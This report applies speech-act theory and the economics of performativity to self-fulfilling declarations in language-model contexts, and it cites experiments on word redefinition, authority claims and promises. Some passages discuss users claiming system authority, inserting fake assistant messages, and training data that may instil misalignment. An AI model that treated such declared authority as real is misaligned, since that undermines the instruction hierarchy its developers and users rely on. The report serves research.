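# Self-fulfilling declarations in language model contexts and what performativity theory predicts about them

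## What is a self-fulfilling declaration in a language model's context?

A self-fulfilling declaration is a statement whose presence helps make it true. For example, a user might write "from here on, 'letter' means 'mouse'" to a language model, which then uses "letter" for the small animal. Or a document in the model's context might contain the line "the next answers will be wrong", and the model then gives wrong answers to questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

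Philosophers and economists study such cases under the name "performativity". The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance performative when saying it is a way of doing something, as with "I promise" or "I apologise". He also worked out the conditions such an utterance must meet to succeed, which philosophers now call felicity conditions. Economists and sociologists later borrowed the word "performative" for theories that change the markets they describe. This report does not use the newer everyday sense, in which a "performative" apology is one made for show.

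### How a model turns context into output

According to course material from Calvin University, a language model takes the document up to the current position as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Vassar College (2025) writes the probability of the token in position i, given all the tokens before it, as P(wᵢ | w<ᵢ). The model learns these probabilities in a first phase of training, which Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes as predicting how a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation continues. Anthropic explains that developers make a chat assistant by having the model complete the "Assistant" turns in a dialogue.

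A language model's context is the text it receives before it produces its next token. The next token depends on every token in the context, including those the model itself produced, though training can teach the model to give some passages little weight. A careless remark in an early reply therefore becomes part of the input for later replies.

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, into which software has packed a list of labelled messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists five labels, or roles. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. People often call these two together "system text". User messages come from the person typing, tool messages hold the output of programs, such as the result of running code, and assistant messages hold the model's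 own replies. When instructions conflict, system messages should override developer messages, and developer messages should override user messages. Tool output, quoted material and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI trains its models to follow this instruction hierarchy but acknowledges that they do not yet fully conform to the document.

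The application assigns each message a role label that is separate from the message's text. A user who types "this message comes from the system" changes the words in the context but not the label, and only an experiment can show whether the model's output changes too. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, although in OpenAI's programming reference, text under this label is presumed to come from the model in earlier interactions. A researcher can therefore insert a promise as if the model had made it and test whether the model's later output is consistent with it.

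A model also has few ways to check what it receives, usually little more than comparing it with other text. It can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out, and it rarely has the user's full situation. A passage influences the model directly only while it stays in the context. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts parts of it, and a declaration that has been cut can act only through any traces it left in the remaining text.

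### From Merton's bank to hyperstition

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the general phenomenon its best-known name, the "self-fulfilling prophecy". Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defines it as a false account of a situation that prompts behaviour which makes the account come true. He starts from a sentence by his colleague W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." His example is an invented bank in 1932, which is solvent until a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. The withdrawals ruin the bank and make the rumour true. In a footnote, he names the counterpart, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

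Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs. He observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. Language models do not fit this distinction neatly, because they are machines, yet a prediction about a model's output becomes one of the causes of that output when someone puts it in the context.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned Merton's idea into a causal sequence. Someone believes that Y is p, the belief leads them to act in a certain way, and the action makes Y become p. For example, a teacher who believes a pupil is gifted teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well. Of Biggs's examples, the placebo response is the most similar to the case of a language model. Unlike in a bank run, where many people act on a bank, the patient who expects relief also feels it. Similarly, a model that receives a sentence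 about its output also produces that output.

A related idea is "hyperstition", a blend of "hyper" and "superstition" that the philosopher Nick Land coined in 1995. The Orphan Drift Archive records his four characteristics of a hyperstition. Only the first, an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", is relevant here; another is a "call to the Old Ones", the deities of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The word has since lost most of its occult associations. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI, it means a self-fulfilling belief. One example there, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is a tip to buy a cryptocurrency; another, for beliefs that a single person holds, is the thought "This pill will relieve my pain". The same page gives the idea a logical form, □P → P, meaning that if the reasoner believes P, then P is true. A self-fulfilling declaration can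 be defined similarly, without assuming that a model believes anything: if P is written in the context, then P comes true of the output, or at least becomes likelier.

A declaration in the context affects only the current conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged. In discussions of AI, "hyperstition" often refers instead to an effect of training. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a March 2025 post collected in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, describes the worry that stories about treacherous AI in the training data permanently change the model.

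### What counts as one

Biggs distinguishes a self-fulfilling prophecy from a belief that merely tracks the facts by asking what would have happened had the belief been different. If a teacher thinks a pupil is talented and the pupil does well, the belief caused the result only if the pupil would have done badly had the teacher thought them mediocre. The same test applies to text in a language model's context, and it rules out two kinds of statement that can seem self-fulfilling. "This conversation is in English", at the start of an English chat, is only a true description, because the chat would stay in English without it. "The next answer will be wrong", placed before a problem that the model cannot solve anyway, is only a forecast that happens to be correct, because the answer would be wrong without it.

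Ordinary instructions are harder to distinguish from self-fulfilling declarations, because they do change the output. "Answer in French" usually produces an answer in French. But an instruction is a request, which the output may or may not comply with, and it is neither true nor false. A declaration states that something is or will be so, and the output can confirm it. Many real examples combine the two. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model how it should interpret a certain word, then asked it to answer questions on that basis. When such a text works, the request may be partly responsible. Researchers can measure how much by testing the request and the statement separately and comparing the results.

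Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand the process and think the belief merely reflects the facts. He therefore excludes driving on the left in Britain, since every driver knows that the rule holds only because others follow it. This requirement is better dropped for language models, because it would exclude one of the most interesting cases, the openly announced change of meaning, in which nobody misunderstands the process.

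What remains covers four kinds of text.

A stipulation fixes a meaning or a rule for the text that follows. Goworek and Dubossarsky gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, sentences to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", before and after redefining a word, for example so that "letter" meant "mouse". Over 870 ordered pairs of words, the average probability of the natural word fell from 18% to 2% after the redefinition, and that of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%.

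A claim of authority assigns a rank to a speaker or a message, such as "I am the administrator" or "you are the senior member of this team". *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on groups of models working together, reports experiments in which clear titles of this kind made two copies of the same model defer to each other unequally. When one model was more capable than the other, that difference outweighed the titles.

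A promise commits its speaker to later conduct. If a model opens a reply with "I will list my sources at the end", that sentence has the form of a promise, and it is still in the context when the model reaches the end.

Statements about the model itself attribute an ability, a feeling or a character to it, as in "you are bad at arithmetic" or "you are calm now". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. One available tool was described as resetting the model's internal state to a neutral baseline, but it did not do this. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average.

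### How to test a claimed effect

Anyone who says that a declaration fulfilled itself is making a claim about causes, and three runs of the model are the least that can support it: one with the declaration, one without it, and one with a control text of similar length and content that announces no effect. Let c be the rest of the context, D the declaration, K the control text, and S the set of outputs that fit what D states. The declaration is self-fulfilling if

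P(S | c, D) > P(S | c) and P(S | c, D) > P(S | c, K).

The first inequality rules out true descriptions and lucky forecasts, since in those cases the output fits just as well when the declaration is missing. Medical researchers have long made the same kind of comparison. Biggs explains that they need a group of untreated patients to measure a placebo response, because some people recover on their own and extreme symptoms tend to drift back towards the average. The comparison is easier to make with models than with people. Experimental subjects expect to be tricked. In one caffeine experiment that Biggs cites, a third of those who got a placebo, and were told so, still believed they had had caffeine. Researchers also can't put the same patient through the same week twice, whereas they can run a model on the same context as often as they like and change a single sentence.

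The second inequality guards against a subtler mistake, because any added text changes a model's output somewhat, whatever the text means. When Goworek and Dubossarsky's redefinition had no bearing on the sentence to complete, the preference between the two words did not flip, but probabilities still rose above their baseline. They attributed this rise to priming, the tendency of a word to become more likely once it has occurred. The added text's length, layout and topic can also affect the output.

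An experiment by Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, shows how badly a missing control can mislead. They trained a very small model on French alone and tested whether placing a short list of French–English word pairs before each question would help it with tests in English. The lists appeared to raise scores by 5 to 9 percentage points, but part of that gain came from a difference in answer format between the two conditions. With the format held constant, relevant word pairs raised the average score from 43.8% to 46.1%, random, unrelated pairs raised it to 46.4%, and a list that paired English words with themselves raised it to 45.4%, so the translations had contributed nothing measurable. Wasserman and Beauchemin now recommend an unrelated prompt of matched length as a routine check.

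İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, applied the two comparisons in sequence. A text must first improve results over a run without it (the "signal gate") and then over a run with a placebo that has the same form but lacks the relevant content (the "content gate"). If it passes only the signal gate, its effect is attributed to its form. İşcan tested this scheme on small models that had to repair their own faulty programs. On 40 difficult tasks, the models produced a program that passed the visible tests in 10 cases when given real information about past errors and in 12 when given the placebo. Every condition allowed four attempts per task, since extra attempts alone would have raised the score. İşcan cautions that failure to beat the placebo does not prove that the two texts are equivalent, and this applies to declarations as well.

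For declarations, the hard part is writing the control, which should repeat the declaration's words and subject and leave out only the announcement. The following pairs show what that might look like.

| Kind | Declaration | Control text | Output to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulation | "Below, 'letter' means 'mouse'." | "Below, 'letter' and 'mouse' both occur." | "letter" where the sense calls for "mouse" |
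| Claim of authority | "This message outranks the others." | "This message follows the others." | obedience to this message when another contradicts it |
| Promise | "I will end with a list of sources." | "Some essays end with a list of sources." | a list of sources at the end |
| Statement about the model | "You will get these sums wrong." | "Some pupils get these sums wrong." | wrong sums |

The last control, a remark about pupils who fail, may itself make errors more likely if the model's output depends on what sort of document the context resembles. The more closely a control resembles the declaration, the more it risks acting as a weak version of it, which would make the comparison understate the effect. A control on a wholly different subject avoids this problem but doesn't rule out priming, so running both kinds is safest. It also helps to reverse the declaration, as Goworek and Dubossarsky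 did by testing every pair of words in both directions. If the text is causing the effect, reversing it should reverse the output.

Szeider's experiment includes a close control, a parallel set of runs in which the models had a tool that only checked whether the system was working. Claude Opus 4.5's distress ratings did not change after it used this neutral tool, but they fell by 1.48 points after it used the tool that promised relief. GPT-5.1's ratings fell by 0.08 and 0.38 points, respectively. When Szeider paired the soothing description with a blander reply from the tool, ratings fell by an average of 1.29 points, about as much as before, so the description was enough to produce the drop. The task stayed impossible throughout, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. Szeider draws no conclusion about whether any inner state changed along with the ratings.

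## What makes a declaration succeed or fail, according to Austin and Searle?

A controlled experiment can show that a declaration changed a model's output, but predicting which declarations should do so requires a theory. For human speech, the usual starting point is the lectures J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955, which an editor turned into *How To Do Things with Words* from his notes after his death. Austin started with failures, asking what had gone wrong when people said the right words but still didn't manage to bet, marry or name a ship.

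### Austin's six conditions

He listed six conditions, in three pairs that he labelled A, B and Γ (the Greek letter gamma).

Condition A.1 requires an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances. Austin gives the example of a Christian husband in a Christian country who tells his wife "I divorce you". He remains married because the people around him do not accept those words as a way to end a marriage. Condition A.2 requires the people and circumstances to suit the procedure. A wedding fails this condition if the groom already has a wife, or if a ship's purser conducts it in place of the captain.

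B.1 requires the participants to carry out the procedure correctly, which rules out wrong or vague wording, such as "my house" when the speaker owns two. B.2 requires them to carry it out completely. If the groom says "I will" and the bride says "I will not", the couple is not married.

The Γ conditions apply to procedures meant for people with particular thoughts, feelings or intentions. Γ.1 requires the participants to have them, and Γ.2 requires them to behave accordingly afterwards. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to breaks Γ.1, while someone who intends to repay it but then spends the money instead breaks Γ.2.

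Austin called a failure under A or B a misfire, in which the person goes through the motions but the act is void. A bigamist's second wedding does not marry him again, though he has committed bigamy. A failure under Γ is an abuse, in which the person performs the act but it is hollow. A borrower who never meant to repay has still promised to. Weddings and promises can each fail in both ways. A groom who says his vows with no intention of keeping them is still married, and a promise that nobody hears, or that the listener does not take as a promise, may not be a promise.

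Austin admitted that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. When someone picking sides at a party says "I pick George" and George grunts "I'm not playing", the failure can be classed under A.1, because no procedure exists for picking people who aren't playing, or under A.2, because George was the wrong person to pick. Austin also allowed that anyone may refuse to accept an existing procedure, and that someone who tries out a new one may "get away with it", like the first footballer who picked up the ball and ran. Users of language models often try out new procedures, inventing rules and formulas as they go.

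### Why he gave up his first distinction

Austin began by contrasting performatives, which succeed or fail, with statements, which are true or false. By the end of the lectures he had abandoned the contrast, because statements can also misfire and performatives can also get the facts wrong. "The present King of France is bald" is void because France has no king, much as a sale is void when the goods no longer exist. A person who announces that there are fifty people in the next room, without any way of knowing, is not in a position to state it and can only guess. Likewise, a warning that the bull is about to charge can be mistaken, and so can a ruling that the batsman is out. Stating something is therefore one act among many, and the theory covers a forecast such as "the next answers will be wrong" as much as it covers a promise.

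Austin replaced the contrast with a distinction between three things a speaker does with a single utterance. If someone says "You can't do that", saying those words with their ordinary meaning is the locution. Protesting is the illocution, the act the speaker performs in saying them. If the other person stops, stopping him is the perlocution, the effect the speaker achieves by saying them. Illocutions depend on convention, so a speaker can make them explicit, as in "I warn you that…". "I convince you that…" does not work, because no convention can make the listener believe it. Austin thought a judge who heard the words could decide which illocution the speaker had performed, but not which perlocution. In economics, Jakob Ortmann draws a similar line between constitutive performativity, where an utterance constitutes the thing it refers to, and reflexive performativity, where it causes changes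 that make it truer or falser.

An illocution still needs what Austin called uptake, which means the hearer has to understand the words and recognise which act the speaker means to perform with them. Once the hearer does, the act "takes effect" by changing what is in order afterwards. For example, after the right person has named a ship the *Queen Elizabeth*, calling it the *Generalissimo Stalin* is out of order, and the ship keeps its name even if people do so.

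### Searle's declarations

The American philosopher John Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, objected that Austin's classification of speech acts followed no consistent principle. He proposed five types, which differ mainly in their purpose and in how the words relate to the world. With representatives, such as statements and predictions, the words are supposed to match the world. With directives, such as orders, and commissives, such as promises, the world is supposed to change to match the words. With expressives, such as thanks and apologies, the speaker takes the match for granted.

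The remaining type is the declaration, which makes the world match its words when it succeeds. Examples are "You're fired", "I appoint you chairman" and "War is hereby declared". If the speaker successfully appoints someone chairman, that person is chairman. Declarations have no sincerity condition, so a person cannot lie in declaring war. Rulings by umpires and judges are a mixed case because they also make a factual claim, which may be a lie. But when an umpire calls a player out, the player is out for the purposes of baseball, whatever the facts were.

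According to Searle, nearly every declaration depends for its success on an institution outside language, such as a church, a state or private property, and on the speaker's position in it. Excommunicating someone, for example, requires a position in a church as well as knowledge of the language. Searle allowed two exceptions. One is supernatural, as when God says "Let there be light". The other, which is more useful here, covers declarations about language itself, such as "I define", "I abbreviate" and "I name".

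Searle's class of declarations includes only some of the statements that matter for language models. A stipulation such as "'letter' means 'mouse'" belongs to the class and needs no outside institution. A claim of authority belongs only if the speaker holds the relevant position. A promise is a commissive, and a prediction such as "you will get these sums wrong" is a representative, so a speaker can succeed in making either one even if the announced event never happens.

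### Four predictions for language models

A researcher applying Austin's conditions to a model needs observable counterparts for them in the context or the output. The following is one possible set.

| Austin's condition | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|
| A.1: accepted procedure | Does the declaration follow a form that is common in written text, such as a glossary entry or the rules of a game? |
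| A.2: suitable people and circumstances | Which role label does the message carry, and what does the rest of the context establish about its author? |
| B.1: correct execution | Does the wording pick out one word, rule or task and say what changes? |
| B.2: complete execution | If the procedure needs a reply, such as "agreed", does the context contain one? |
| Γ.1: required intentions | Does the context suggest that the speaker means the declaration and could act on it? |
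| Γ.2: fitting later conduct | Does the later output fit the declaration? |

The counterpart for Γ.1 is the weakest, since text contains only indirect evidence of intentions. The derivation also assumes that a model's output tends to fit a declaration to the extent that people would treat the act as valid. Neither philosopher supplies this assumption. Austin's conditions determine whether an act has taken place, not whether people go along with it. The reason for the assumption is that models learn from text by people who mostly do go along with valid definitions, appointments and rules. Four predictions follow, none of which Austin or Searle made.

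Stipulations within a familiar practice should hold better than bare forecasts. Contracts, textbooks and board games all contain definitions, and Austin observed that "I define X as Y" commits the speaker to using the terms that way. No comparable procedure makes a forecast come true. If a forecast comes true because someone has read it, that is a perlocutionary effect, and Austin thought almost any utterance could have almost any such effect in sufficiently special circumstances. His theory therefore allows for self-fulfilling forecasts but gives no rule for when to expect them. A fair test would compare a stipulation and a forecast that announce the same output, such as "below, 'letter' means 'mouse'" and "below, the writer will keep putting 'letter' where 'mouse' belongs".

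Whether a declaration succeeds should depend on the speaker's standing. Austin remarked that a person told to pick up wood on a desert island can answer "I don't take orders from you", but that this answer wouldn't work with a captain on a ship. Researchers can imitate this difference in standing by moving one sentence from a user message to a system message and changing nothing else. Searle makes an exception for declarations about language, since any competent speaker may define a term. Standing should therefore matter a great deal for "this message outranks the others" and very little for a definition.

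Later text that contradicts a declaration should undo it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, drawing on the philosopher Marina Sbisà, points out that a person can withdraw a claim, or a promise if the other party allows it, whereas nobody can take back a punch. After a complete retraction R, the output should fit the declaration D about as often as if D had never been in the context:

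P(S | c, D, R) ≈ P(S | c).

A model could easily fall short of this, because the words of D remain in the context and may continue to prime the output. The theory also implies that contradictions differ in strength. A sentence that merely uses "letter" in its old sense violates the stipulation but doesn't cancel it, just as calling a ship by the wrong name doesn't rename it. The person who gave the definition can cancel it by saying "Ignore that definition", so this explicit retraction should have the larger effect.

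A promise the speaker cannot keep should still count as a promise, though a hollow one. According to Austin, "I promise to be there" implies that the speaker intends to be there and expects to be able to. If either is missing, the promise is insincere, but it is still a promise. An honest mistake about one's abilities does not generally void it either. Suppose a model with no access to email writes "I will email you the file tonight". Later text should then be consistent with a real promise, perhaps including an apology for the delay, although no email arrives.

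### Can a language model take part in a speech act?

Some philosophers deny that language models can promise or perform any other speech act. Reto Gubelmann argues that to speak is to act, that acting requires intentions, and that models have none. His test is whether it makes sense to distinguish a model's deliberate wrong answer from a malfunction, and he thinks it does not. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen starts from the premise that models cannot learn or understand causal relations. He infers that they cannot have a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others, which he thinks speech acts require.

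Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, applied this view in an experiment. They collected 179 comments from three Reddit communities, with 4,045 human replies, and had GPT-3.5 write 537 replies. They estimated how much of each comment one could recover from a reply. The model's replies stayed closer to the comments than the human ones did, by 2.71 bits on their measure, and Rosen and Dale attribute the gap to the illocutionary intent that people have and the model lacks. But they assumed this lack at the outset. The result is not evidence that models have no intentions, because the same gap could arise if replies from one program, instructed to write at most a paragraph, vary less than replies from thousands of Reddit users.

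If the objection is right, the prediction about hollow promises changes. A person who promises insincerely abuses the procedure but has still promised. A system that cannot mean anything is more like the horse appointed consul in another of Austin's examples. It is the wrong kind of participant, so the act misfires. But readers may still treat its output as a promise. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people who regard chatbot output as communication cannot help ascribing promissory obligations to it.

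The other three predictions still apply because they need the model only as an audience. They concern whether the model's output changes as a hearer's behaviour would when a person makes a declaration or a document contains one. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) gives the hearer a similar role in communication from model to human, by making the meaning of a model's output depend on the uptake of the human who reads it. Gubelmann himself offers a reason to expect something like uptake from models. According to Gvoždiak's *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), he holds that the norms of language use leave traces in training data, which models can in principle learn.

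The nearest experimental evidence concerns a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. Reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet does not. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense, using 200 propositions. In one version of the story, a pupil asserted the whole sentence. In another, the pupil read the first half from a worksheet and then said they didn't believe it. Acceptance was higher in the worksheet version, by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models' judgements therefore depended partly on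 which act the speaker was performing.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by working out what the speaker must believe. They asked each model what a speaker could say in a given state of knowledge, and separately which states a speaker could be in after saying it. The two sets of answers did not match. The reasoning of some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases, which suggests that they were applying a rule they had read about. A remembered rule can produce the right response to a declaration that resembles one common in training data, which is enough for the predictions in those cases. A model that relies on such rules may have none to apply to an unfamiliar declaration. Judging a sentence in a story is also easier than letting a sentence govern one's own later output.

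### Derrida's objection

Austin set aside words spoken on a stage, in a poem or in a soliloquy as "parasitic" on ordinary use. In "Signature Event Context" (1972), the French philosopher Jacques Derrida argued that this exclusion cannot hold. A formula such as "I do" works because people can recognise and repeat it, which means they can also quote it, act it out or copy it into a new setting. The possibility of quotation is therefore part of what makes the formula work, and no description of the context can rule it out. Writing is the clearest case, since it still functions when its author is absent.

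Language models face a situation close to the one Derrida had in mind. All text in a model's context is detached from its author, and the same sentence may be an instruction, a line of dialogue or an example in a manual. Adding a label such as "the following is only a quotation" does not establish which it is, because someone may have quoted the label too.

However, his argument rules out only a guarantee of success, and the four predictions concern probabilities. Context may still make an act much more likely to succeed, as the large effect of the worksheet in Zheng and colleagues' experiment illustrates. Austin and Derrida do lead to different expectations about quoted declarations. If Austin's exclusion holds for models, having a character in a story say "'letter' means 'mouse'" should remove the declaration's effect on the text outside the story. Derrida's view gives reason to expect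 that some of the effect will remain.

### How rare are pure declarations?

Almost everything people type to a chatbot is a request. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. They counted 977 of the earlier prompts and 984 of the later ones as directives, meaning that the user wanted information or a task done. The other 39 were greetings, thanks and similar remarks. None of the prompts used an explicit formula such as "I ask you to translate the song".

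Pure declarations are therefore probably rare in ordinary chats, but the study doesn't measure how rare. Its coding scheme had only two main categories, so "from here on, 'letter' means 'mouse'" would most likely have counted as a directive. The 367 directives phrased as assertions, such as "I need this song translated", could also include some declarations. The count of zero covers only formulas for making a request, so we don't know how often people write "I define". The sample also contains no system text, which Šekrst and Karlić expect to differ considerably from what users type, including in "a certain kind of performativity".

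Users also often ask for a task without naming the action they want, and the share of task prompts that did this rose from 37.1% in 2023 to 52.0% in 2025. A user might write "here is the song" and expect a translation. Longer conversations explain part of the rise, but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%. Austin noticed the same ambiguity in speech, where "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a description. A model that constantly has to read statements as requests may well read a declaration as one too. Its output would then match the declaration because the model was following an implied request. The clearest tests of the theory will therefore use declarations that nobody would take as a request, such as a prediction that the model will answer wrongly in a conversation where the user plainly wants right answers.

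## What does the study of self-fulfilling theories in economics predict?

Austin's theory covers forecasts but gives no rule for when a forecast will come true because it was made. Sociologists have looked for such a rule in financial markets, where traders have sometimes made a theory of prices more accurate by using it. The best-documented case is a 1973 formula for pricing options.

### From speech acts to markets

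The French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's word to the study of economics in the late 1990s. He argued that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy" rather than merely observing it. By "economics" he meant any activity aimed at understanding or equipping markets, inside or outside universities.

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives the example of the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists who trained with Milton Friedman and his colleagues. They rebuilt Chile's economy under General Pinochet along the free-market lines they had learned. Because they had the support of a dictatorship, the case is little evidence of what a theory can do without one. The options market is a more useful example, because nobody could order traders to adopt a formula.

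MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, distinguishes several grades of performativity. Performativity is generic when people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use some piece of economics, and effective when that use affects what happens. Effective performativity has two special cases: Barnesian performativity, in which using a theory makes the economy more like the theory, and counterperformativity, in which using it makes the economy less like the theory. Barnesian performativity is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who stressed how many social facts hold because people treat them as facts. For example, metal discs are money if everyone accepts them as payment, and Robin Hood is an outlaw if the king designates him one.

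MacKenzie chose not to simply borrow Merton's term "self-fulfilling prophecy" because a prophecy works through belief. But a theory built into software, routines or printed tables can affect prices even if the people using them doubt the theory or have never heard of it.

### How traders made a formula more accurate

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Someone might pay for the right to buy a share for $100 in a year. If the share then trades at $130, the holder gains $30, and if it trades at $80, the holder lets the option lapse. The puzzle was how much such a right should cost today.

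Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, solved it with an argument about risk. Suppose a bank sells the option and buys some of the shares at the same time. If the share price rises, the bank loses on the option and gains on the shares. By constantly adjusting the number of shares it holds, the bank can in theory cancel the risk altogether. A riskless position should earn the same as a riskless loan, since otherwise traders could make certain profits from the difference. For a simple option to buy, this fixes the price V:

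V = X·N(d₁) − E·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(X/E) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

X is the share price today, E the price at which the holder may buy, T the time left in years, r the riskless interest rate and N the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility σ measures how much the share price fluctuates. If X and E are both $100 and the interest rate is 5%, a one-year option should cost $10.45 at a volatility of 20% and $14.23 at 30%.

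Volatility is the only quantity in the formula that traders cannot look up or read off the contract, but they can enter an option's market price and solve for σ. The result is called the "implied volatility". If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their exercise price E. Economists made this the main test of the formula.

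At first the formula fitted option prices only roughly. MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation And Its Worlds* that Black and Scholes checked it against a New York broker's records and found that sellers of options generally got favourable prices. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, and its early prices fitted even less well. Black then began selling sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used them to find pairs of options on the same share in which one was overpriced by the formula and the other underpriced. They sold the first and bought the second, which pushed both prices towards the formula's values. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining gaps were too small to matter economically.

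Marti and Gond (2018), in *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?*, add that the formula spread partly because traders' old rules of thumb tended to give higher prices, so those who used the formula gained market share. By the mid-1980s, most traders used it, and market prices differed from its values by less than 1%.

The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely at the riskless rate, and that there is no penalty for selling borrowed shares. In 1973 all three assumptions were badly wrong. Trading later became cheaper, partly because of technology. But the exchange's lawyer recalled that the formula had also ended the complaint that options were gambling, which helped the market grow. Regulators also let professional traders buy shares entirely with borrowed money, as long as their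 holdings stayed close to the number the formula recommended. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the formula succeeded because markets changed and traders acted on it, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, and futures on another index, the S&P 500, fell by 29%. If price changes followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the formula assumes, a fall in the futures of this size would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Afterwards, the formula fit prices markedly less well. Implied volatility has varied with E ever since, a pattern traders call the "volatility skew".

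The formula may have contributed to its own failure. Before the crash, many investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a technique based on option theory that was meant to limit losses by selling as prices fell. If enough investors do this at once, their selling deepens the fall. MacKenzie considers this a possible case of counterperformativity but thinks nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

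Sociologists of finance have since distinguished three ways that using a formula can undermine it. Hedging based on the formula can disturb the price behaviour it depends on, as may have happened in 1987. People can also game a formula that others use to judge them. For example, a bank that knows how a rating agency calculates risk can design bonds that get a good rating but default more often than the rating implies. Lastly, someone can defeat a forecast on purpose by using a formula known to exaggerate a danger, so that people take precautions that make the danger less likely.

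A sceptic could reply that the formula was correct and that traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie answers that traders would then not have departed from it after 1987. This is a good argument against the view that the formula always gives the right price, but traders may also have learned in 1987 that crashes are more likely than they had thought. MacKenzie responds that the true pattern of price changes cannot fully explain such a large skew.

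Older records weaken MacKenzie's case somewhat. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared modern option prices with those of the nineteenth century, long before the formula, and found qualitatively the same patterns in both, including the skew. Price levels did move much closer to the formula in modern times. However, the main change, a sharp fall in implied volatility relative to the actual movements of shares, appeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. A central marketplace may therefore have caused part of the shift that he credits to the formula. Economists cannot settle the matter because they have no comparable exchange where traders never saw Black's sheets.

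### Why most theories do not make themselves true

Option pricing is also an unusually favourable case. Healy (2006), in *The Scottish Verdict*, reviewed the four groups of financial theories in MacKenzie's book and found very mixed results. The capital asset pricing model, which relates a share's expected return to its sensitivity to the whole market, became part of the vocabulary of investing and so had effects in MacKenzie's terms, but using it did not make it fit the data better. The efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information, became more accurate in some cases. When researchers published exceptions to it, investors traded on them, and some disappeared while others persisted.

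Healy warns against two versions of the thesis, the trivially true one that people produce markets by their actions and the false one that any formula would come true if sufficiently important people adopted it. MacKenzie also rejects the second. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, buyers who relied on those prices would have steadily lost money, and other traders would have profited from the error until people stopped using the formula.

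The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss argued that "objective reality" and "human nature" limit which theories can become self-fulfilling. One of their examples is a theory that assumes people know everything. According to Marti and Gond, people who acted on such a theory would keep making mistakes, and onlookers would see no evidence that it worked.

Marti and Gond divided the process into three steps to explain its failures as well as its successes. A new theory must first lead some people to experiment. Their experiments must then produce anomalies, which are visible events that fit the new theory but contradict what most people expect. Finally, the anomalies must persuade others to change their practices. The process can stop at any step. For instance, managers may cite a theory only to justify a decision they have already made, or its effects may have nothing to do with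 its content. If a new pricing method kept traders at their desks until late, it might reduce rush-hour traffic, but this would not make the method more accurate.

Two conditions influence each step, and Marti and Gond find all six in the options market.

| Step | What helps | In the options market |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Tools that make the theory usable | Black's price sheets |
| Experiment | Powerful early supporters | Financial economists and leading trading manuals |
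| Anomalies | Visible effects | Traders worked face to face and watched each other |
| Anomalies | Little counteracting behaviour | Rivals could not know which positions to trade against |
| Change of practice | Discontent with existing methods | Traders using the old rules lost heavily in April 1978 |
| Change of practice | Convinced people who explain the anomalies to others | Professors put the formula in textbooks |

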